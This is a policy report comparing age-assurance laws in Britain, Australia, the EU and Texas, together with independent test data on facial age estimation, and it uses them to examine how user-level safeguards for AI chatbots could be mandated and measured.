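# What age assurance regimes reveal about mandating user-level safeguards for frontier AI

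## Age checks and AI safeguards that depend on the user

Age assurance is any process for deciding whether a person is above or below a set age. Shops did this long before the internet. A cashier selling alcohol looks at the customer and, if in doubt, asks for a document. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Age assurance systems* (2025), an international standard, covers any decision about whether a person is old enough, in person or online, whether for tobacco, a weapon, entry to a venue or a web page.

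Legislators have tried to require age checks online since the 1990s. In the United States, the courts mostly stopped them. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) describes how judges struck down laws such as the Communications Decency Act on free-speech grounds, and how this changed in June 2025, when the Supreme Court let a Texas law on adult websites take effect. Germany has required pornography providers to check ages since 2002, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026). Governments have since extended age limits to social media accounts, app stores and chatbots.

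An AI company may want one model to behave differently for a child, a security engineer and somebody in crisis, and a government may want to require that. In each case the company has to learn something about the user and act on it. Age checks, which are used to keep children off websites, are the largest attempt so far to make a digital product work this way, and there is a public record of the tests, mistakes, penalties and evasion.

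### Four ways of establishing age

Self-declaration means accepting the age that users give. A brewery's website asks visitors to click "I am over 18", and anyone who clicks gets in. The method costs almost nothing and exposes almost no personal data, but it stops only children who answer honestly. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), guidance from the UK's communications regulator, lists it among the methods that cannot be "highly effective", the standard British law sets for age checks on pornography. Experts disagree over whether it counts as age assurance. The ISO/IEC definition covers processes that "verify, estimate or infer" age, which excludes self-declaration.

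Age verification relies on an identity document or an official record of date of birth. To open an account, a customer photographs a driving licence and often takes a selfie so that the checker can match the face to the card. Lueks and colleagues also describe an indirect version, in which the user logs in to a bank that already has their date of birth, and the bank confirms their age to the company. Both versions are about as reliable as the documents behind them. A company that receives a photographed licence sees the customer's name and licence number as well as the date of birth, whereas a bank could confirm only that the customer is over 18, though some banks might send more.

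Age estimation uses physical or biometric traits, most often a facial image. The user looks into a phone camera, and software trained on many faces of known age estimates how old they are. This requires no document, which helps teenagers and adults who have none, and the software doesn't need to identify the user. But the estimates are imprecise, especially for teenagers and young adults, the group that most age limits concern.

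Age inference draws on other facts about the user, such as account history or behaviour on the service. The UK Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) gives the example of an account that has been open for more than 16 years. Its holder must be at least 16, so the platform does not need to ask their age. A linked credit card can also be used as evidence of age, but a debit card cannot, because British children can hold one.

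The boundaries between these methods are not firm. Lueks and colleagues, for instance, classify credit cards as verification. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications and found researchers using "age verification" for document checks, facial estimates, self-reported birthdays and bare access rules. This loose usage matters because a passport and a typed-in birthday can both produce the result "over 18", and a service that receives only the result cannot tell how much to trust it.

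ISO/IEC treat age as one attribute of a person's identity, and a checker can often establish it without learning the others. It is harder to confirm that someone is a qualified doctor or works for a particular hospital without learning their name.

### Two kinds of error

Any check that sorts people into eligible and ineligible can make two kinds of error. *Age Assurance Rules* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), a guide for policymakers, uses the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" instead of "false positive" and "false negative", because readers lose track of whether a positive result means entry or refusal. In a false acceptance, the service treats an ineligible user, such as a minor, as eligible. In a false rejection, it treats an eligible user, such as an adult, as ineligible. The false acceptance rate is the share of ineligible users who are accepted, and the false rejection rate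 is the share of eligible users who are rejected.

An imaginary adults-only service uses facial age estimation to screen 100 would-be users: 20 minors and 80 adults, most of whom are in their twenties. Some 17-year-olds look older than some 20-year-olds, so the estimates for minors and adults overlap. The service must choose a pass mark, which is the minimum estimated age for entry.

| Pass mark (estimated age) | Minors let in, out of 20 | Adults turned away, out of 80 | Total mistakes |
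|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 21 | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| 25 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

With the pass mark at 18, the false acceptance rate is 30% and the false rejection rate is 5%. Raising the mark to 25 keeps out every minor but also 40% of adults. The software separates minors from adults equally well in all three rows, and only the pass mark changes. As long as the estimated ages of minors and adults overlap, a mark that excludes more minors will usually exclude more adults too. A regulator might still prefer the bottom row, which has the most mistakes, if letting in one minor does far more harm than inconveniencing several adults.

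A service can partly escape the trade-off. Better software narrows the overlap and can lower both rates together. The service can also add a second check by setting a pass mark above the legal age and asking anyone who falls below it for stronger proof instead of refusing them. Ofcom tells providers that use age estimation to adopt this higher mark, called a challenge age or buffer. The 16 rejected adults in the table's middle row could then show a document, which would take a minute and reduce their privacy, but those without one would still be refused.

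Testers often summarize an estimator's accuracy by its mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. That figure alone isn't enough to calculate either error rate, because both also depend on how close people's ages are to the cutoff. An estimator that is off by two years on average will make almost no wrong decisions about forty-year-olds but a great many about seventeen-year-olds.

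The effect of an error rate also depends on the mix of users. Suppose only 2 of the 100 users were minors. With the pass mark at 21 and the same rates as before, the service would turn away about 20 adults to stop two minors. The rarer the people a check is meant to catch, the more innocent users it inconveniences for each one it catches. A check for would-be attackers among an AI model's users has this problem to an extreme degree.

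All these figures assume that people show their own faces and do not try to cheat, so Winecoff and Cooper treat accuracy and resistance to cheating as separate properties that need separate tests. Circumvention means passing the check by deception, for example with an older sibling's passport, while bypass means avoiding the check, for example by moving to a website that has none. Even a very accurate estimator cannot prevent bypass, because the child never takes the check.

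### Safeguards for everyone and safeguards for some

A user-level safeguard is a safety behaviour of an AI system that depends on a fact about the person using it. A universal safeguard, such as refusing to produce sexual images of children, applies to everyone, so the system's maker doesn't need to know who is asking.

A company can often address the same risk either by applying one safeguard to all users or by varying it with the user's age. Tech Policy Press noted that in September 2025 OpenAI prohibited its chatbots from creating sexual content for any user, although those guardrails sometimes failed. The alternative was a single product with guardrails that adjust to the user's verified age. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, Australian rules require a companion chatbot (one built to act as a friend or partner) either to stop generating sexually explicit material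 or to put appropriate age assurance in place. Similarly, Lueks and colleagues explain that under British data protection rules, a service likely to attract children must either treat all its users as children or find a reliable way to tell children from adults.

A safeguard that applies to every user needs no personal data, and nobody can evade it by lying about their age. But it also restricts people who don't need protection. A user-level safeguard lifts those restrictions for people who first prove they qualify. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, for example, states that adults keep full access to legal adult content, but that some services will now ask them for proof of age.

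The first example is a chatbot that checks users' ages and limits romantic role-play for minors. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes a European Commission proposal, the EU KIDS Act, that would require AI companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. The proposal also covers general chatbots. A false acceptance would let a 14-year-old engage in adult romantic role-play, while a false rejection would give an adult a more restricted chatbot.

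Trusted access programmes, in which an AI company relaxes some restrictions for users whose identity or purpose it has checked, work in the opposite direction. For example, a model might by default give a cautious answer to anyone who asks for code that exploits a software flaw, but give the working code to someone who has shown that they test systems for a living. Requests from a defender and an attacker may be identical, so the text alone can't show which of them is asking. A false acceptance could give a criminal a working exploit and harm third parties who never used the model, while a false rejection leaves a hospital's security team without help it needed.

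The third case, a model that responds differently to signs of distress, is more like age inference than an identity check. The model infers distress from the conversation, then slows down, drops the jokes or offers a crisis line. This is a user-level safeguard because the model changes its manner only after a user mentions self-harm, whereas a crisis number at the foot of every chat would be universal. A novelist who gets an unwanted helpline number loses very little, but a suicidal user whom the model fails to recognise may die, so a designer can set the trigger low. The same reasoning would fail if the response were to lock the account or call the police.

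All three designs also need a rule for users the company knows nothing about. A chatbot that treats unknown users as adults gives children a reason not to reveal their age, while one that treats them as children gives every adult a reason to submit to a check. For the security model, the cautious default is the obvious choice, so professionals have to prove their status.

### Three steps

In both an age check and a user-level safeguard, the service establishes a fact about the user, applies a rule to that fact, and changes what the product does. For example, a visitor to an adult website takes a selfie, and the software estimates that they are 31. The rule admits anyone whose estimated age meets the threshold, so the page opens. On a chatbot, the account holder's history suggests they are about 14, the rule forbids romantic role-play with users under 18, and the model redirects the conversation.

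Ma and colleagues divide the process more finely, into evidence, evaluation, claim and decision. The first three parts establish the fact. A user submits a document, a person or a system examines it, and the result is a claim such as "over 18". The division helps to show where a process has failed, because different organisations often handle different parts. A specialist firm may examine the passport while the website decides whom to admit, so someone wrongly refused may not know which of them to complain to.

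Even a perfectly accurate age check protects children only if the service then changes in a way that makes it safer for them, for example by blocking notifications at night or turning off a chatbot's long-term memory of past conversations. Winecoff and Cooper write, "Age assurance is not itself a safety intervention". A law that only requires companies to collect or pass on users' ages makes no product safer.

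Limiting what children see requires classifying users, classifying content and matching the two, as Lueks and colleagues point out. Classifying content is harder for AI systems than for websites. The owner of a pornography site can label its library in advance, but a chatbot composes each reply during the conversation, so the system must recognise romantic role-play as it happens, perhaps after an hour of harmless talk about homework. Errors in classifying users and content also compound. If the age check catches 90% of minors and the model recognises 90% of romantic exchanges, and the two kinds of failure are independent, the safeguard works in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the cases it was meant for.

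The facts also differ in how long they stay true. A person who has turned 18 remains over 18, so one good check can last for years as long as the same person keeps using the account. But a security engineer can change jobs, a user can become distressed mid-conversation, and a user's purpose can change from one question to the next.

### The main regimes and their dates

- United Kingdom: Online Safety Act duties began on 17 January and 25 July 2025, on Ofcom's timetable, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) gives 26 May 2027 as the start of the under-16 account rules.
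- Australia: the under-16 account rules began on 10 December 2025 and the Age-Restricted Material Codes on 27 December 2025 and 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*.
- European Union: the Commission published guidelines under the Digital Services Act on 14 July 2025, as Munch reported in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors under the DSA* (2025), and proposed the EU KIDS Act, which is not yet law, on 17 September 2026, as Smalley reported in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (2026).
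- US states: more than 20 had age-check laws for pornography sites by September 2025, by Tech Policy Press' count, and California's rules for operating systems are due by 2027, according to Ma and colleagues.

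## How the laws define an adequate age check

A law that requires an age check has to define when the check is good enough, because even clicking "I am over 18" is a kind of age check. Legislators can regulate the check, by requiring it to separate children from adults effectively or to use an approved method. They can regulate exposure, so that a company breaks the law if children regularly reach harmful material. Or they can regulate effort, so that a company complies by taking sensible steps even if some children still get through. Most laws combine these duties.

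### Britain: "highly effective" checks

Section 81 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires sites that publish their own pornography to use age verification or age estimation to ensure that children "are not normally able to encounter" it. The check must also be "highly effective" at telling children from adults. A site with a highly effective check still breaks the law if visitors can see explicit thumbnails before completing it.

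The word "normally" means that a site is not in breach just because one determined teenager gets past its check. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) accepts that some children will get round a check, and tells providers to counter the methods that children can easily use. The duty also applies to each service separately, so a site does not fail it when a child who is blocked there finds pornography on another site.

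Other parts of the Act cover services where users post the material. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), if children are likely to use such a service, it must apply highly effective age checks to keep them from pornography and from suicide, self-harm and eating disorder content. A service that prohibits all this material for everyone is exempt.

Ofcom treats the provider of an AI tool that can generate pornographic images as a pornography publisher, but suggests that the provider could avoid the section 81 duties by blocking certain prompts, filtering the output or removing pornography from the training data. These duties exempt text-only pornography, so chatbots that write erotica are left to other rules.

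The Act does not define "highly effective". Section 82 instead requires Ofcom to publish examples of checks that meet the standard and checks that don't. Ofcom's guidance sets four criteria, and a check has to satisfy all of them:

- Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age in laboratory tests. The results also determine the challenge age: if tests show a significant risk of misjudging a 17-year-old by seven years, Ofcom suggests 25.
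- Robustness is how well the method works in actual use, with poor lighting, cheap cameras and children who cheat. One safeguard is liveness detection, which confirms that a real person is in front of the camera and not a photograph.
- Reliability means that the same input gives the same result and that the evidence is trustworthy. Providers need to keep monitoring software that learns from data, because it can become less accurate as its users change.
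- Fairness means that the method avoids bias, for example by making similar numbers of errors for different ethnic groups. An adult who has no passport does not count as a fairness problem. Ofcom covers that under a separate principle, accessibility, which providers only have to consider.

Ofcom also lists seven methods that can meet the standard for an age limit of 18. They include photo-ID matching, facial age estimation, credit card checks and open banking, in which the user's bank confirms that they are over 18. Digital identity services check a person's age once and then confirm it to other sites. British mobile networks block adult sites until the customer proves their age, so a site can check with the network whether the block is still on. Email-based estimation infers a person's age from where else they have used their email address. For example, an address registered with a mortgage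 lender probably belongs to an adult.

The list of methods is open-ended, and using one of them is "not a guarantee" of compliance. Ofcom gives the example of a site that uses photo-ID matching, a listed method, but fails because children can pass with a fake document or a still image of an adult.

Ofcom has not set a numerical threshold for an adequate age check. Providers should measure their error rates and make sure the results are good enough. (In the guidance, a "positive" is a user whom the software classes as a child, so a "false negative" is a false acceptance.) Ofcom explained in *Age checks to protect children online* that it had decided against thresholds such as 99% accuracy "at this stage", but might add them as testing methods, industry standards and independent research develop.

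A single accuracy figure would be a poor test. Ofcom's guidance defines accuracy as the share of all decisions that are correct. If one visitor in a hundred is a minor, a site that admits everyone is 99% accurate by this measure. A useful threshold would have to limit false acceptances and false rejections separately.

### A second British age limit, at 16

The British government wants to use the same standard for social media. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) announced on 15 June 2026 that platforms would no longer be able to offer their services to under-16s. Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December 2026. Both Houses must still approve them before they become law, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026). If both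 do, the age limit for accounts will begin on 26 May 2027.

The House of Lords wanted the statute itself to mandate age verification, but the government instead chose a broad power to make regulations later, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). That power became section 214A of the Online Safety Act in April 2026.

The regulations cover platforms that let users view other people's content and have an infinite feed. They also cover platforms that combine persuasive features, such as visible likes or disappearing stories, with prominent ways for users to interact. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport expects the list to include TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Discord and Pinterest, but not messaging apps or services mainly for listening to music. Covered platforms will have to use "highly-effective age checks".

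An age check that is highly effective at 18 may be useless at 16. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published on 29 October, accepted four methods: photo-ID matching, bank checks, digital identity services and facial age estimation, preferably with a second method as backup. Ofcom dropped credit cards, mobile network checks and email-based checks because they can only show that someone is 18. A platform that relied on credit cards alone would keep out nearly every 15-year-old, but also every 16- and 17-year-old, who are entitled to an account.

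According to Stanciuc, all four remaining methods need photo ID at some stage. Ofcom estimates that about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID. The rest would have to get it because of a rule meant to exclude younger children.

### Australia: "reasonable steps"

Australia's legal test differs from Britain's, although the British government's fact sheet describes Australia's ban as the model for its own. Under the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024, a platform must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. Because this is a duty of effort, an under-16 with an account is evidence that the steps may have been inadequate, but does not by itself prove a breach.

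The Act does not define "reasonable". The eSafety Commissioner's guidance, issued in September 2025, requires no particular technology and sets no error rate. It calls for methods that are accurate, hard to cheat, respectful of privacy and suited to the platform's risks, and it does not allow platforms to rely on self-declaration alone. Platforms should also find and deactivate existing underage accounts, make it hard for those children to sign up again, and let people challenge mistaken decisions.

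eSafety does not expect every user to take a test. A platform can first use what it already knows, such as the age of the account, and ask for a facial estimate or a document only if the answer is unclear. What counts as reasonable therefore depends on the company. A large network with ten years of data about its users can do things that a new one cannot.

The Act does bar platforms from making government ID or an accredited digital identity the only way to prove age. Orrick's *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026) contrasts this rule with the British plan, under which the law firm expects a range of alternatives. An Australian platform that demanded a passport from everyone could break the law even if it excluded almost all children.

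The Australian duty applies to accounts, not to what children see, so a platform does not breach it when a 14-year-old watches public videos without logging in. The British account limit would have the same gap, and the government intends to lay further regulations by May 2027 to stop platforms from offering features such as infinite feeds to people without accounts.

British ministers present "highly effective" as a tougher standard than Australia's "reasonable steps", according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), an article on VPNLab, a site about virtual private networks. The wording is stronger, but it sets no numerical threshold, so Ofcom has to judge a check by what the provider tested and which known weaknesses it fixed. An Australian investigator assessing reasonable steps would look at much the same evidence.

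### The European Union: safety first, then the check

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to keep those minors safe and secure and protect their privacy to a high standard, through measures that are "appropriate and proportionate". It does not oblige platforms to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor, so the duty does not automatically imply an age check.

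In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission explains how it will apply the article. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when it investigates a platform. A platform should first assess its risks and decide whether it needs to restrict access by age. For pornography and gambling, or where national law sets a minimum age for a service, the guidelines recommend age verification. For lower risks, age estimation can be enough, but self-declaration is not adequate in either case.

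The Commission judges a method by its accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. All but non-intrusiveness resemble Ofcom's criteria. The non-intrusiveness criterion means that an accurate check can fall short because it takes more personal information than the risk justifies. Providers in Britain must also meet privacy requirements, but mostly under separate data protection law.

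Most of the guidelines concern the product rather than the age check. For example, they recommend that platforms make minors' accounts private by default and change how they recommend content to minors. Article 28 is therefore closest to a duty about exposure to harm, although the word "proportionate" makes a platform's effort relevant too. A platform could have a flawless age check and still breach the article by showing 14-year-olds a dangerous feed.

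### Texas: methods written into the statute

Texas took the opposite approach in House Bill 1181, passed in 2023, which lists the methods sites can use. The law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the material on the site is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors can provide digital identification or use a commercial system that relies on government-issued ID or "public or private transactional data", such as mortgage, education or employment records.

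The Texas law mainly specifies what kind of check a company must install, and it sets no maximum error rate. It doesn't mention facial age estimation, which uses neither an identity document nor transactional data, although both Ofcom and eSafety allow it. The law leaves some flexibility by requiring only that a method based on transactional data be "commercially reasonable". Texas can seek a larger penalty if minors reach the material because a site broke the verification rules, but not if a minor gets past a check that follows them.

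The one-third threshold is also precise, but it applies to the share of a site's content that is pornographic, not the total amount. A small site devoted to pornography therefore has to check every visitor, while a huge social network with far more pornography in total may not have to check anyone.

### One site with an approved method, one without

The difference between these duties is clearest when judging an age check by its method gives a different answer from judging it by its results. Suppose that 1,000 minors try to enter each of two imaginary websites. The first, the document site, asks for a driving licence and a matching photograph but accepts still images, so children upload a parent's licence with a picture of the parent, and 400 get in. The second, the behaviour site, infers age from how people have used their accounts, and only 10 minors get in. Both sites wrongly reject the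 same small share of adults. The laws cover different kinds of service, but for comparison the table applies each law to both sites.

| Law | Document site: 400 of 1,000 minors admitted | Behaviour site: 10 of 1,000 minors admitted |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Fails | Can pass, if it proves its results |
| Australia's minimum age law | Probably fails | Probably passes |
| EU guidelines | Falls short | Depends on the risk |
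| Texas H.B. 1181 | Probably passes | Fails |

In Britain, the document site almost exactly matches Ofcom's example of non-compliance. An Australian investigator would ask whether the company knew about the trick and could have stopped it. Since liveness detection is widely available, the site would struggle to argue that its steps were reasonable. The European Commission would object that the check is not robust. The Texas statute allows checks that use government ID, as the site's does. A prosecutor could argue that a system so easy to fool does not "verify" anything, but would have to persuade a court.

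A site in Texas cannot rely on inferring age from behaviour, however well the method works, because the statute does not list it. British law is open to methods beyond the seven listed. The Online Safety Act defines age estimation as any measure designed to estimate a user's age or age range, which is broad enough to include inference from behaviour. But Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of these systems, and tells services to replace or supplement them unless they can show, with reliable evidence, that they are using them in a highly effective way. The EU guidelines could accept inference where the risk is moderate, but for pornography they treat anything less than verification as a supplement or a temporary measure.

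The behaviour site would also have trouble proving that it admitted only 10 minors. A company does not know which children its system has missed, so it needs a separate test on people whose ages are known, or a sample of accounts that somebody checks by other means. An inspector in Texas, by contrast, can establish in an afternoon which method a site uses. A law based on results is fairer to the behaviour site, but much harder to enforce without good measurements.

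### A check with nothing attached to it

Even the behaviour site's impressive figure measures only who got in, not whether any child was better off. Winecoff and Cooper, writing for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, argue that an age check is not itself a safety measure, so a law should require checks only together with duties to act on the result. Checks reduce privacy and convenience somewhat for every user, including adults, and a mandate with no duty to act does this without making anyone safer.

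They also advise legislators against aiming to stop every child. Coming close to that goal would require more identity documents, repeated checks or tightly locked devices, and it could prevent parents from deciding that their own child may use a service. They recommend aiming for a measurable reduction in a particular harm, such as sleep lost to notifications, and judging the law by that.

The British pornography rules and the Texas law pass this test simply, because both require the site to keep the material from anyone who fails the check. Australia's law also specifies an action, refusing the account, though its benefit depends on what children do without one. The EU's Article 28 fits the argument best because the duty to make the service safe comes first. California's rules for operating systems are a harder case, because they require a phone or computer to pass the user's age bracket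 to apps, which changes nothing by itself. But an app developer who receives the signal then knows when a user is a child, and this can trigger duties under other laws. Winecoff and Cooper's objection applies where a duty is missing, so it is weaker where another statute already imposes one.

The argument also matters less for a service that children should not use at all, such as a pornography site, which has nothing left to adjust once it has turned a child away. It matters most for a service that admits both children and adults, such as a general-purpose chatbot.

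### Flexible standards and precise ones

Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, defended flexibility when the regulator published its assessment for age 16. According to Stanciuc, she told the BBC that countries with strict rules for pornography sites had found that the rules did not work, and that platforms should choose what works for them from the options Ofcom has identified. A fixed list can also go out of date. If facial estimation became more accurate than document checks, a Texas site could not rely on it until legislators changed the law. Services also differ in the information they already have. A bank app has its customers' dates of birth, whereas a website without accounts has no information about a visitor.

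But a company subject to a flexible standard may not know what it has to do to comply. Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom's guidance on age checks for porn sites* reports that Yoti, which sells age checks and would benefit from clearer demand for them, complained that the guidance needed more detail. The government later wanted more detail too. Biometric Update's *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify what highly effective age assurance* quotes a letter in which Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, asked the regulator to assess what the standard "looks like" at 16. Vagueness also leaves room for companies to choose cheaper checks. Ofcom found in July 2026 that some services had left out liveness detection or a challenge age, even though its guidance recommends both.

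Winecoff and Cooper want regulators to set accuracy rates for each method and for the system as a whole, with penalties for false rejections as well as false acceptances. Without penalties for false rejections, a company could satisfy the regulator by turning away large numbers of adults. The system needs its own rate because they also want companies to offer several methods, so that nobody has to own a passport. Suppose one method admits 1% of the minors who try it and another admits 10%. If minors can try both, and the two fail independently, the share who get in is 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or 10.9%. A regulator that tested each method separately would miss this higher combined rate.

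Texas specifies the methods companies must use but sets no maximum error rate. A law could instead set maximum error rates and let companies use any method that meets them, which is the idea behind New York's numerical limits. Under such a law, the site that checks behaviour would comply and the site that checks documents would not. A British company that lets in 5% of minors could also determine whether it complies, which it cannot do from Ofcom's guidance.

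An error rate means little without a standard test. A company could report an error rate near zero by testing its software on eight-year-olds and forty-year-olds, but the same software might fail badly on people aged 16 to 20. A regulator that sets a maximum error rate therefore also has to specify the ages of the people in the test, the conditions in which they use the software, and whether they try to cheat.

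## What independent tests found about age estimation error

The two most detailed public tests of facial age estimation are a trial the Australian government funded before its under-16 account rules began and an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which updates its results several times a year. In the Australian trial, the software rarely turned away people well above an age limit but accepted a large share of the children just below it.

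### From a face to a yes or no

Rijo's *Explaining facial age estimation* (2026) describes software that predicts a person's age as a number, such as 19.4 years, from a photograph or a single video frame. The software is usually a neural network, which developers adjust until its estimates come close to the true ages of the people in its training photographs.

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), the estimation part of the Australian report, describes software that estimates age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. The service then checks whether the estimated age meets its pass mark.

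With a pass mark of 18, estimates of 18.1 and 45 both produce the result "over 18", so the result doesn't show how close the decision was. This is one reason the Age Check Certification Scheme considers estimates unsuitable, for now, as reusable proof of age in a digital wallet. A service that received the stored result might not know what pass mark the original check used or when it took place.

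For *n* people with true ages *a* and estimated ages *e*, the formula for the mean absolute error is:

mean absolute error = (|e₁ − a₁| + |e₂ − a₂| + … + |eₙ − aₙ|) ÷ n

The vertical bars remove any minus sign. If the software estimates a 17-year-old at 19 and a 30-year-old at 29, the mean absolute error is (2 + 1) ÷ 2, or 1.5 years.

Mean absolute error ignores direction, so it can hide a tendency to guess too high. A program that overestimates everyone's age by two years has a mean absolute error of two years, and would admit every 16- and 17-year-old to an adults-only service. If it instead guessed two years too high for half its users and two years too low for the rest, its mean absolute error would be the same, but it would admit only half of those teenagers.

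### How a challenge age works

The table shows how a hypothetical program would treat people who have just reached each age. The program's mean absolute error is 1.5 years, about the same as the best products in the Australian trial. The figures assume that its errors follow a bell curve and are too high as often as too low.

| True age | Accepted with the pass mark at 18 | Accepted with the pass mark at 21 |
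|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2% | under 1% |
| 16 | 14% | under 1% |
| 17 | 30% | 2% |
| 19 | 70% | 14% |
| 20 | 86% | 30% |
| 25 | over 99% | 98% |

With the pass mark at 18, the program accepts 30% of 17-year-olds and refuses 30% of 19-year-olds. Its average error is just as large for 25-year-olds, but it almost never refuses them, because it would have to underestimate their age by more than seven years.

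Raising the challenge age to 21 cuts the share of 17-year-olds accepted to 2%, but 86% of 19-year-olds are then estimated to be under 21 and need a second way to prove their age. British shops take the same approach under Challenge 25, asking alcohol buyers who look under 25 for identification. *Age Assurance*, the law firm Wiggin's summary of Ofcom's July 2026 report, compares the challenge age that online services should use to this practice.

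A service can also set a lower mark and refuse anyone estimated to be below it outright. The Age Check Certification Scheme gives the example of a service for over-18s that accepts people estimated at 21 or over, refuses those estimated at under 15, and asks everyone in between for more proof. This spares obvious children a request for documents. But a service using the imaginary program this way would also refuse about 2% of 19-year-olds without giving them a chance to show a document.

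### The Australian trial

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a certification body in Stockport, England, ran the trial and published its report in August 2025. Thirteen vendors, including Yoti, Persona, Luciditi and Privately, took part in the age estimation tests. Most of their products estimated age from faces, but Needemand's used hand movements. The testers concentrated on products already on the market or close to it. They tried the products with school students and mystery shoppers, ran automated tests, interviewed the vendors, and checked whether the products behaved as the vendors described.

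The best products had mean absolute errors of 1.3 to 1.5 years. The summary gives two totals for the number of facial image tests, 27,457 in its text and 28,514 in the accompanying graphic, a difference of about 4%.

The summary also states that most products had a true positive rate of at least 92% at the 18+ threshold when the estimated age was 19 or more. The true positive rate is the share of eligible users whom a product accepts, so this probably means that most products accepted at least 92% of adults when the pass mark was 19. The rate alone cannot show that a product works, because it does not count the minors who passed, and a product that accepted everybody would score 100%.

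The products as a group were less accurate than the best ones, with a mean absolute error of 3.24 years for ages 10 to 12, 2.15 years for ages 16 and 17, and 3.68 years for ages 21 to 30. Although the error was largest for the oldest of these groups, the Age Check Certification Scheme concluded that accuracy improves with age, partly because developers have more training data for older people. Photographs of children are hard to obtain because children cannot legally consent to their use and developers need permission from parents or guardians.

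### What happened at 16

The results at 16 matter most for Australia's account limit. The trial combined the results of six products, using a pass mark of 16 and no challenge age:

| True age | Number of tests | Accepted as 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |
| 19 | 2,084 | 94% |
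| 20 | 1,174 | 96% |
| 21 and over | 1,321 | 99% |

The products accepted 15-year-olds in nearly three-quarters of tests and children under 13 in a quarter of tests. These figures leave out two products that the testers excluded for consistently poor performance at this age limit.

The software must have tended to overestimate young teenagers' ages, because closeness to the limit of 16 cannot fully explain these results. If the estimates had been too low as often as too high, the products would have accepted fewer than half of the 15-year-olds. The mean absolute error for 15-year-olds, 3.02 years, does not show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

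With an age limit of 13, seven products also accepted 45% of 10-year-olds, 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds, and wrongly refused 24% of 13-year-olds. Yet elsewhere in the same document, the Age Check Certification Scheme says that a check for over-13s reliably rejects children such as 11- and 12-year-olds.

The document's false rejection rates are also inconsistent. The text gives 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds, but the table gives 13.9% and 8.7%. A platform that planned its fallback around the figures in the text would expect far fewer teenagers to need it than one that used the table.

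The Age Check Certification Scheme's advice on challenge ages has a more basic problem. It recommends a pass mark of at least 19 for an age limit of 16 because, it says, the products consistently accepted more than 95% of users only from age 19. (The table gives 94% at 19.) But that is the acceptance rate for people who are actually 19, tested with a pass mark of 16. Raising the mark to 19 would keep out more children, but it would also turn away far more 16- and 17-year-olds, who are entitled to an account.

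The Age Check Certification Scheme calls it "a fundamental misunderstanding of the capabilities of age estimation" to test whether the software can enforce an exact age by itself. A service has to accept some error near the age limit, or set a higher challenge age and offer another method to eligible people whose estimated age falls below it.

*Part A*, the main report of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, states that "age assurance can be done in Australia" and that the testers found no substantial technological limitations. The table of results at 16, which covers the software alone, narrows that conclusion. For age estimation near a legal limit, the conclusion can only be true of software combined with a suitable pass mark and a fallback.

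Some customers had not worked out how to combine the parts. The testers found services that were unsure how to set the pass mark, and products that returned only a yes or no, with no indication of uncertainty. Six vendors let customers choose their own buffer, and seven supported a fallback to identity documents.

### The dispute over bias

An estimator can be accurate on average but inaccurate for a particular group. Darker skin reflects less light, so a camera records less detail for the software to analyse. Many public collections of training photographs also overrepresent light-skinned Western adults.

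The Age Check Certification Scheme compared results by skin tone, using the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification with six types. The mean absolute error was 2.55 years for the two lightest types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest. The darkest group's average error was about 18% larger than the lightest group's. The darkest group also had the fewest tests, 2,268 out of 23,040.

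To decide whether this difference was acceptable, the testers adapted the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission created to identify possible discrimination. In their version, a group's mean absolute error had to be between 0.80 and 1.25 times the average for all groups. The group with the darkest skin passed, with a ratio of 3.01 ÷ 2.72, or 1.11. The testers chose this rule because IEEE 2089.1, an international standard for online age checks, mentions a 1% limit without making clear what the 1% measures.

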